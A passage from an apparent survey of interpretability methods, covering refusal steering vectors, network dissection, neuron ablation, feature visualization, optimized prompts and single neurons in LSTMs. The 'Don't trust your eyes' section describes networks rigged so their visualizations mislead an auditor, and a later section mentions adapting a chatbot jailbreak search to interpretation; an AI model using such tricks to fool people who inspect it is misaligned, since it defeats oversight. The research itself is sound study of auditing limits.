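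Braun also computed vectors for the same behavior from seven kinds of prompt, and the vectors pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports a similar result for eleven kinds of refusal, from safety concerns to requests beyond the model's abilities. Their directions differed, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. An analysis with SAEs suggested that the directions share a core of features and differ mostly in the style of refusal. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found that CAVs for one concept depend heavily on the pictures used, which was a reason not to read much into any single vector. This dependence matters less for steering if several vectors work, but steering successfully with a vector doesn't show that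 it is the model's own representation of the concept.

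## Network dissection and the labelling of neurons in image models

In network dissection, researchers start from a single neuron and look for the concept that matches it best, whereas to find a concept activation vector they start from a concept and look for a matching direction in the network. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for image classifiers. Until then, people had mostly worked out what a neuron responds to by looking at the images that activated it most, which takes too long for a network with thousands of neurons.

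### Matching a neuron to a concept

The method needs pictures in which people have marked where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into Broden, a dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts ranging from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black".

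A neuron in an image network outputs a grid of activations for each picture. For each neuron, the researchers found the threshold that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of positions across all the Broden pictures. They then enlarged each grid to the size of the picture and marked the pixels above the threshold. This gives a mask M of the places where the neuron responds most strongly. They compared it with the mask L of the pixels that have a given label, using the intersection over union:

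IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Both counts are totals across all the pictures that have labels of that type. If M covers 200 pixels, L covers 300 and they share 100, the union is 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels and the IoU is 0.25. Each neuron gets the label with the highest IoU and counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04. To summarize a layer, the researchers counted how many different concepts had at least one detector.

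The cut-off is low. In the example, the two masks would need to share only 20 pixels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the 2017 paper doesn't explain this choice and that even its best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3. Bau and colleagues reported that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This finding supports their comparisons between networks, but not the label of any particular neuron.

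A low IoU doesn't always mean a bad label, because the size of a neuron's mask limits its score. The mask always covers about 0.5% of the pixels, so if trees cover 5% of them, a neuron that responds strongly only to trees can score at most 0.5/5 = 0.1. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron with an IoU of just 0.09 for airplanes. On a separate collection of photographs, it still distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

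### Detectors by layer and network

Bau and colleagues checked the labels on AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognize scenes such as kitchens. Paid raters saw the 15 image patches that most strongly activated a neuron and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. The phrase was either the automatic label or a description that a person had written. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, breaks the results down by type of concept. The table covers only neurons that people could interpret, and its two middle columns leave out the few that stood for materials or scenes.

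| Layer | Neurons people could interpret | Colors and textures | Objects and parts | Human description accepted | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 122 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 144 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 130 | 91% | 71% |

Early layers mostly respond to colors and textures, and later ones to objects. The automatic labels are poor in the first layer and fairly good in the last. The 2020 study found a similar progression in the deeper network VGG-16. Neurons in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part, while those two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part.

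The number of concepts with a detector also differed between networks, rising roughly with depth from AlexNet through GoogLeNet and VGG to ResNet. Networks trained on scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained on pictures of single objects, perhaps because recognizing a scene involves recognizing several objects in it. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One of them, trained to add color to black-and-white pictures, had almost no color detectors.

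Networks with more detectors were not always more accurate. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of concepts with a detector.

### Single neurons and random directions

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that single neurons were no easier to interpret than random mixes of neurons. If so, there would be little reason to label neurons rather than other directions in activation space. Bau and colleagues tested the claim on the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They multiplied the neurons' activation vector by a random rotation matrix Q, which replaces each neuron with a mix of all 256.

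Suppose neuron 1 responds to dogs and neuron 2 to cars. A 45-degree rotation replaces their activations a₁ and a₂ with (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₂ − a₁)/√2. The first responds to both dogs and cars, so neither label fits it well. But the rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it by multiplying by the transpose of Q.

After the rotation, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above, the network reached an accuracy of 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. Neurons in this network therefore match human concepts far more often than random directions do, but the network can be almost as accurate when they don't.

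The experiment compared single neurons only with random directions, so a direction chosen to fit a concept, such as a concept activation vector, might match that concept better than any single neuron. The experiment also showed that judging a direction only by the pictures that activate it most can mislead. One random direction looked like a consistent detector of heads in those pictures, but its IoU over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single neuron.

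### Switching neurons off

Like a successful probe, an overlap with trees doesn't show that the network uses the neuron to represent them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, tested this on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. They used a segmentation model, a network that labels pixels, to find the objects in the generated pictures. They then forced a set of neurons to zero or to a high constant value and measured

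effect = (object's share of pixels with the neurons on) − (its share with them off)

In a GAN that draws conference rooms, switching off 20 of a layer's 512 neurons could erase most of the people, curtains or windows, with a different set of 20 for each. Switching off the neurons for tables and chairs only made them smaller or sparser. The researchers suggest this is because every conference room in the training data has them. When they switched on neurons for doors in a GAN that draws churches, doors in a matching style appeared on buildings, but not in the sky or on trees. Later layers evidently suppress a door that doesn't fit its surroundings.

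They had chosen these sets of neurons by searching for the largest effect. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues instead chose the 20 neurons with the highest IoU for trees, which tests the labels more directly. Switching them off removed 53.3% of the tree pixels from 10,000 pictures of churches and revealed walls and windows behind the trees. The labels had therefore identified neurons that help draw trees, but other neurons must draw them too, because almost half of the tree pixels remained.

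Switching neurons off can also reduce visible glitches in a GAN's pictures. A person could find 20 neurons associated with glitches in about ten minutes by looking at the pictures that activated each neuron most strongly. Switching those 20 off reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random neurons left it at 43.17. These scores are for pictures in which the faulty neurons were highly active, so the improvement on typical pictures is presumably smaller.

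The 2020 study's classifier was a version of VGG-16 that recognizes 365 kinds of scene. It could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Network dissection had matched the four neurons that mattered most for this task with snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing them reduced accuracy to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the researchers kept those 20 and removed the layer's other 492 neurons, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. Results for the other scenes were similar on average.

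These results are unlikely to be an artifact of selection, because Bau and colleagues used one set of pictures to rank the neurons and another to measure their effect. But they chose the neurons by their effect and looked at the labels afterward. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that recognizing a scene depends on a few neurons, but weaker evidence that those neurons are labelled correctly.

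### Do networks need selective neurons?

Around the same time, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, questioned whether neurons with a clear preference matter at all. They measured each neuron's selectivity for a class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favorite class and μ_rest is its average for the other classes. Averages of 3 and 1 give a selectivity of 0.5. They then switched off neurons one at a time and measured how much the network's overall performance fell. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and this damage was only 0.095. In a network for small color photographs it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less, mostly because of the early layers. They concluded that studying highly selective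 neurons may be misleading.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as snow, which are closer to what network dissection labels. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy also hides the damage from removing a neuron. In a network that distinguishes 365 scenes, losing 50 points of accuracy on one scene lowers the average by only 0.14 points. Switching off a neuron in AlexNet that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Switching off a neuron for waterfalls reduced accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

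For more than half of the neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 percentage points. Picking the worst of 365 classes for each neuron exaggerates the effect a little, since some class will do badly by chance. But in the examples, the affected classes fit what the neuron responds to, which chance would not explain. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the original finding that a neuron's selectivity is a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy, though they found it predicts the largest effect on any one class well.

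Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need to develop selective neurons during training, which can't be learned by switching off neurons in a finished network. They added a term to the training objective that penalized or rewarded selectivity. With a penalty, one network's accuracy rose by more than 2 points. In another, they cut average selectivity to two-fifths of its normal level with no loss of accuracy, and to about a twentieth with a loss of about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. They also checked that the penalty had not just moved the selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons.

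The findings are compatible. Many networks rely on selective neurons for particular classes, but a network trained differently can work without most of that selectivity. How much labeling neurons reveals about a network therefore depends partly on how it was trained.

### From one word to a description

Network dissection gives each neuron a single label from a fixed list, which misdescribes polysemantic neurons and neurons whose concept isn't on the list. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the single label with a formula that combines concepts using AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used a beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each length and extends only those.

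In "Compositional Explanations of Neurons" (2020), Mu and Andreas labeled neurons with logical formulas instead of single concepts. Network dissection had labeled one neuron "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts, which included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, raised the IoU to 0.17. Over all 512 neurons in a layer of ResNet-18, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase is almost guaranteed, because a longer formula has more ways to fit. It is more informative that, after inspecting 128 neurons and their formulas, they judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

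A formula can still misdescribe a neuron if Broden has no label for what the neuron detects. Mu and Andreas found a neuron described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" that actually detects vertical rails. They also found that easily described neurons don't always go with accurate predictions. The image classifier was more accurate on inputs that activated neurons with higher IoU (r = 0.31), but a network that judged whether one sentence follows from another was less accurate on such inputs (r = −0.60), because its neurons with simple descriptions followed crude rules, such as responding to particular words.

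The formulas still described only the top 0.5% of activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divided each neuron's activations into several ranges, from weak to strong, and searched for a formula for each. A neuron's label often depended on the range, and preliminary tests suggested that the network uses several ranges in its decisions. A label based on the strongest activations may therefore describe only part of what a neuron does.

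*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that always finds the formula of a given length with the highest IoU, which beam search can miss. Suppose a neuron responds to brown horses. "Horse" also covers white horses and "brown" also covers furniture, so both may score too low to be among the top ten, and beam search then never tries "horse AND brown". The new algorithm calculates the highest IoU that each partial formula could still reach and discards those that cannot lead to the best formula. When concepts overlapped, 10% to 40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best. The guarantee covers only IoU, and the formula with the highest IoU can still be a poor description of the neuron.

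All of these methods need pictures with marked regions, and *CoSy* (2024) points out that they mainly suit convolutional networks. Other researchers therefore turned to models that connect pictures with language. MILAN, which Evan Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, writes a free-form phrase for the image regions that activate a neuron most. It favors phrases that fit those regions better than they fit regions in general, so it chooses "dog's face" over "animal" when both are true. MILAN doesn't need the fixed list, but it still relies on top activations.

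CLIP-Dissect, from Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng, removed the need for human labels. It uses CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits a picture, to compare every picture with a long list of words. A neuron's label is the word whose ratings best match the neuron's activations. Labels must still come from the list, but anyone can add words to it without marking pixels.

MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an agent that runs experiments. A vision-language model proposes what a neuron responds to, generates or edits pictures to test the idea, checks the activations and revises its description. If a neuron seems to respond to dogs on grass, for example, the agent can test it on pictures of dogs indoors and of grass without dogs, which may be too rare in a fixed collection of photographs.

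### Testing the scores themselves

Researchers produced labels in many ways, and they also measured the quality of those labels in different ways. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 scores. In one example, a neuron that responds only to pets is shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the pictures activating the neuron that show the concept. It is 1 for "pet" but also for "animal", which is too broad. Precision is the share of the pictures showing the concept that activate the neuron. It is 1 for "pet" but also for "dog", which is too narrow. IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", so the right label scores highest.

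They turned this into two tests, inspired by the randomization test for saliency maps. Both start from a label that describes the neuron well. The missing labels test removes the label from a random half of the pictures that have it, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds the label to random other pictures until twice as many have it, which imitates a label that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. For some of the scores, the table gives the share of neurons for which the score fell, averaged over several image and language models. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, and also do so on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

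| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

Besides IoU and correlation, only the F1 score, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. Most failures occurred because neurons are active on so few inputs. If a neuron is active on 10 of 20,000 pictures and the label initially marks exactly those 10, adding the label to 10 wrong pictures lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995 but halves the IoU. The mean activation difference is the neuron's mean activation on pictures with the label minus its mean on pictures without it. If the neuron outputs 1 on its 10 pictures and 0 elsewhere, removing the label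 from 5 of the 10 lowers this score only from 1 to 0.99975.

Several of the failing scores are in common use. When raters look at a neuron's top pictures and say whether a label fits, they measure recall. Raters judged network dissection this way in 2017, so the 71% approval in AlexNet's last layer can't rule out labels that are too broad. Oikarinen and Weng had evaluated CLIP-Dissect in nearly the same way. The MAIA team used a version of the mean activation difference on generated pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that tests on generated pictures can't detect labels that are too narrow, because such tests leave out other inputs that activate the neuron. Correlation also fails if researchers compute it on a sample in which half of the inputs are the ones that activate the neuron most strongly, a shortcut that studies of language-model neurons have used.

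Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient, and their other experiment supports this. They took neurons whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and checked whether each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0, correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81, precision 0.80 and recall 0.67. IoU, the score network dissection introduced for this purpose, therefore did hardly better than precision, which had failed the missing labels test. This is probably because IoU treats all activations above the threshold as equal, and no single threshold suits every neuron. Final-layer neurons are also an easy case because each has a correct label, while a polysemantic neuron in a hidden layer may have no short correct label.

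## Feature visualization

Feature visualization synthesizes an image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. A person then looks at the image, so the method needs no labels, unlike network dissection, which can find only concepts that someone has labeled. Feature visualization produced some of the field's most striking pictures, but in later experiments people learned more about neurons from ordinary photographs.

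### From noise to an image

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the technique, also known as activation maximization, in 2009. It uses the same kind of gradient as a saliency map, but to change the image rather than to explain it. If f(x) is the neuron's activation for an image x, the researcher starts from random noise and repeats

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

where η is a small step size. The network's weights stay fixed. If a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ from two pixels, for example, a step with η = 0.1 brightens the first pixel by 0.2 and darkens the second by 0.1, which raises the activation by 0.5. In a real network, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains, the procedure generally finds only a local maximum.

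Optimizing an image to activate a neuron, without further constraints, usually produces a mess of fine, repetitive patterns that activate the neuron strongly but don't look like anything recognizable. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) sorts the remedies into three families. The first penalizes differences between neighboring pixels or blurs the image at every step, which removes noise but also weakens real edges. The second shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, which favors patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes. Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues had introduced the random shifts in 2015. The third searches only among images that a generative model can produce. These images look the most realistic, but it's hard to tell what comes from the neuron and what from the generative model.

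Olah and colleagues optimized each image over 2,560 steps. Before each step, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. They also built the image from waves of different frequencies instead of single pixels, which made broad patterns easier to form.

Researchers synthesized images, rather than just looking for photographs that activate a neuron, mainly to separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. For instance, if the photographs that most activate a neuron all show dogs on grass, a synthesized image with fur but no grass suggests that the grass doesn't matter.

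A single synthesized image can mislead too. One neuron's image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, so the neuron probably responded to fur. Photographs that activated the neuron supported this, including one of a spoon similar to fur in color and texture. Another neuron's images mixed cats, foxes and cars.

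### People did better with photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what a neuron will do. Participants saw reference images that activated a neuron in GoogLeNet very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. To make the task easy, the researchers took the new photographs from opposite extremes of the neuron's activations.

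The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesized reference images, 92% with photographs, and close to the 50% expected from guessing with no references. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts on these networks did no better than lay people. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy was 65% with a synthesized image and 73% with a photograph.

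The photographs had an advantage, since the images to be judged were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues chose this design because people want to know how networks handle natural images. That seems a reasonable choice, but the design doesn't test the claim that synthesized images are better at isolating causes.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) by asking people to predict how covering part of a photograph would change a neuron's activation. People were right 68% of the time with synthesized images and 60% with no reference images. Simpler displays helped about as much. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring an explanation by how much it improves the accuracy of people's predictions, which in this test was 8 percentage points for synthesized images.

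### Newer models are no easier to interpret

Researchers had tuned feature visualization largely on GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, since with more neurons there is less need for one neuron to represent several things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-choice task with 767 neurons from nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

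None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, though slightly less often for the most modern designs than for the oldest. Photographs were more helpful than synthesized images in every model where the researchers tried both. The researchers made no synthesized images for the vision transformers because they found no method they trusted. Synthesized images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a network) were more helpful than those from the ordinary version, but still far less helpful than photographs.

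Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder for two of the models by using photographs at about the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations, and their counterparts at the weak end, instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy with synthesized images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. So even the 80% mostly reflects an understanding of a neuron's most extreme responses. The study covers only single neurons, and its largest model is very small by current standards. Directions that mix many neurons might be easier to interpret.

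### Networks with misleading pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's visualizations can be unrelated to how it processes photographs. They began by building such networks on purpose. Suppose F is the activation of a neuron that responds to feathers and D that of one that responds to donuts. The researchers trained a classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the noise and synthetic patterns that occur during feature visualization. They then added a neuron A that computes

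A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The neuron therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut.

Using this trick, they scrambled the visualizations of the whole last layer of GoogLeNet, while its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A variant made the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. Synthesized images usually activate neurons far more strongly than any photograph does, so another method, which needs no classifier, adds units that respond only to activations that strong. It gave all 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualization, with no change in accuracy.

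These networks matter mainly if a company wants to deceive an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an ordinary GoogLeNet. They visualized the neurons of its last layer, each of which stands for a known class, and fed the images back into the network. If the visualization for "cat" reflects how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They scaled the similarity between activations so that 1 means as similar as for two photographs of the same class and 0 as similar as for photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

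A score below 1 isn't surprising, because photographs of one class often share backgrounds that a visualization may leave out. A score near 0 in the middle layers is harder to explain, since those layers are supposed to detect parts of objects. The experiment used only one visualization method and only last-layer neurons, so other methods might do better.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that better methods can't remove the problem entirely. Suppose a user knows exactly which images activate a neuron most and least, and how strongly. If the user guesses that any other image produces an activation halfway between these two values, the error is at most half the difference between them. For neural networks in general, no way of using the two images guarantees a smaller error, or even a correct guess about whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

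Two simple functions illustrate the reason: 0.9x + 0.1y and 0.1x + 0.9y, where x and y are the brightness of two pixels, from 0 to 1. Both functions reach their minimum of 0 when the pixels are black and their maximum of 1 when they are white, so their visualizations are identical. But if the first pixel is white and the second is black, the first function gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. Of the types of function in the paper, only constant functions and linear functions of a single number allow exact predictions.

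Like the impossibility theorem for SHAP, this result concerns what the method can guarantee. It doesn't show that visualizations are uninformative about typical networks, and the 82% accuracy in the first human experiment suggests that they carry some information.

### Visualizations as hypotheses

Defenders can reply that the technique was never meant to be used alone. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualization by itself would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and called it a building block to combine with other tools. For the dog-fur neuron, they formed a hypothesis from synthesized images and checked it against photographs. The 2020 posts on circuits describe more extensive checks on neurons that seemed to detect curves. The researchers measured responses to artificial curves at different angles, examined the weights feeding into the neurons, and built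 a working substitute by setting weights by hand.

This is a good defense of the circuits work, whose conclusions about curves don't depend on the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using visualizations to explore but not to confirm. However, the defense gives no reason to draw hypotheses from synthesized images when photographs are easier to obtain and lead to better predictions.

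### Top examples became the default

Most researchers now begin with the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron or SAE feature, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) write in *ADAPT* that searching a dataset for these inputs is the standard approach for language models. Often a language model then interprets the inputs. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, GPT-4o receives the passages that most activate a feature, describes what they have in common and gives the feature a score. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) traces this practice to a 2023 system from OpenAI, which scored a description by having GPT-4 use it to predict activations. A later system called Delphi cut the cost about 150-fold.

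*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted the procedure to images. One model captions each patch of the images that most activate a feature, and a language model infers the feature's concept from five of those images. A language model then uses the concept to predict the activations in five other top images and five random ones, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This score didn't correlate with the usual measures of SAE quality, and those didn't correlate with each other. But half of the test images are top examples, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that this shortcut makes correlation an unreliable score.

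Top examples can also mislead people, as they did with neurons in BERT. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest activations came from text about nuclear weapons, while weaker ones came from text about international conflict in general. In image models, whole pictures may be too coarse, so *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows top patches instead, because many features in early layers respond to only a few patches of an image.

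Synthesized images have made a modest return since 2025. *SALVE* (2025) generates them for SAE features instead of neurons, with much the same constraints as in 2017. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that such hand-designed constraints can bias the result and proposes a replacement. Neuroscientists also use the technique. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes images designed to activate chosen parts of the human visual cortex. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) uses synthesized images to confirm that directions match their descriptions, such as "vibrant blue plumage", a use that Geirhos and colleagues advised against.

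### Optimized prompts

Gradient ascent doesn't work directly on text, because there is no word slightly to one side of "dog". Early attempts optimized the vectors that represent words and then switched to the nearest real words, but this could lose most of the activation. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, instead adapted a method for finding prompts that make chatbots misbehave. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible word swap would raise the activation, runs the model on some of the most promising swaps and keeps the best. Because this alone produces gibberish, they maximized

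L(t) = f(t) + (λ/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier words)

where f(t) is the activation for a prompt t of n words or word fragments, and p is the probability that a language model gives to each one. A larger λ favors more natural text. They ran the search with several values of λ at once, so that users could choose the trade-off afterward.

One neuron in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model responded to "i.e." and "for example". The search found that combining the two as "ie for example" activated the neuron more strongly, and that it also responded to the misspelling "exmaple". Few datasets would contain enough such cases for researchers to notice them. But at lower activations, the neuron responded to many unrelated prompts.

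Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, tested this method and two improved versions on 205 SAE features. For about 95% of features, each method produced fairly natural text that activated the feature more strongly than the best passages from a corpus. The corpus passages for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but the optimized prompts showed that famous people from the past activated it even more. Another feature had a misleading automatic description, and the prompts showed that the feature mostly responded to the number "1".

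The gradient estimate used to choose word swaps is a first-order approximation, like attribution patching, and it is noisy. Cardoso and colleagues found that highly ranked swaps were hardly more likely to help than others on the shortlist, though they included more of the big improvements. Their method, which starts with a gradient-free search, reached higher activations than the original chatbot attack on 70% of 486 features. Three raters, including one of the researchers, also found its prompts easier to interpret. Rewarding natural text did not make the original attack's prompts clearer.

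These methods need a new search for every feature. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write the text directly. The writing model receives a direction in the activations of a 27-billion-parameter model and is rewarded during training for how closely the activations for its text match that direction. With eight attempts per feature, its text activated 89% of 512 SAE features it had not trained on, and for about 30% it exceeded the strongest activation found in a corpus of 10 million words and word fragments.

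The generated text was more useful than real passages for some tasks but not others. For each of 334 steering vectors, a language model read eight texts and picked the matching concept from ten candidates. It was right 96% of the time with generated texts and 61% with passages from the corpus. For SAE features, real passages worked better, which is closer to the result for photographs. Descriptions based on generated text identified only 38% of the new passages that activated a feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on real passages. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the generated text, since they rewarded the model that wrote it for the single best match and not for covering everything that activates the feature.

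## Single neurons in language models

Top examples and optimized prompts can suggest what a neuron in a language model responds to, but researchers have long disagreed about whether single neurons are worth studying. Some neurons in the recurrent networks of the 2010s were very easy to interpret. Neurons in later models often seemed to mix unrelated things, and from 2023 many researchers turned to SAE features instead. More recent experiments suggest that they moved away from neurons too early, at least for some purposes.

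### Cells that track quotes and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained small language models to predict the next character of a text. They used *War and Peace*, which has about 3.3 million characters, and 6.2 million characters of source code from the Linux operating system. They focused most of their analysis on LSTMs, networks that here read a text one character at a time and carry information forward in memory cells. At each character, a cell's value changes from c to

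f × c + i × g

The network computes f, i and g from the current character and its previous state. Both f and i lie between 0 and 1; f determines how much of the cell's old value stays, and i determines how much of the new value g is added. For example, a cell could track quotations if an opening quotation mark gave f = 0, i = 1 and g = 1, a closing one gave f = 0 and i = 0, and every other character gave f = 1 and i = 0. Its value would then be 1 inside quotations and 0 outside.

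Anyone can choose such numbers by hand, but as far as Karpathy and colleagues knew, nobody had shown that training on real text produces them. They found one cell that turned on inside quotations and another that tracked line length, starting each line at a high value and falling slowly until the line ended. In the models of Linux code, some cells turned on inside comments or in the condition after an "if", and one rose with the depth of indentation. The quotation cell kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although the training procedure could directly detect dependencies of at most 100 characters. They suggest that such cells develop on short passages and then generalize to longer ones.

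The evidence for these cells was text colored by each cell's activation, which shows what a cell responds to but not whether the network relies on it. The LSTMs beat a model that sees only the last 20 characters, especially on special characters that depend on text much further back. This would be expected if the network used its quotation and bracket cells, but it doesn't show that any particular cell was responsible.

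### The sentiment neuron

Two years later, a team at OpenAI found a neuron that could be used both to classify text and to control the text the network generated. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a type of LSTM with 4,096 units for about a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network learned only to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually one character. They then trained linear classifiers on its activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and found that one unit's weight stood out from the rest.

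A simple threshold on this unit classified the sentiment of IMDB film reviews correctly 92.30% of the time. A classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, so this one unit seemed to contain nearly everything the network retained about sentiment. A strong earlier method that learned from labeled reviews had reached 91.87%, and the best result at the time was 94.09%.

Radford and colleagues also held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. At 1, it produced sentences such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money. The control was imperfect, since the negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences, but this was the kind of causal test that nobody had run on the quotation cell. It resembles steering with a vector that has a single nonzero entry, except that steering adds to the neuron's value, while they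 fixed it.

This neuron may have been so clear partly because the network was trained only on reviews, where knowing whether the writer is pleased helps to predict almost every later sentence. The network did less well on Yelp's reviews of businesses, where its accuracy rose by little more than one point as the number of labeled examples grew about 10,000-fold. Radford and colleagues suspect that the network, having been trained on product reviews, had not learned about things like hospitality and location.

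### Neurons as memories

In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, most of the neurons are in the MLP blocks, which are also called feed-forward layers. Leaving out constant terms, a basic MLP block computes

output = Σ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

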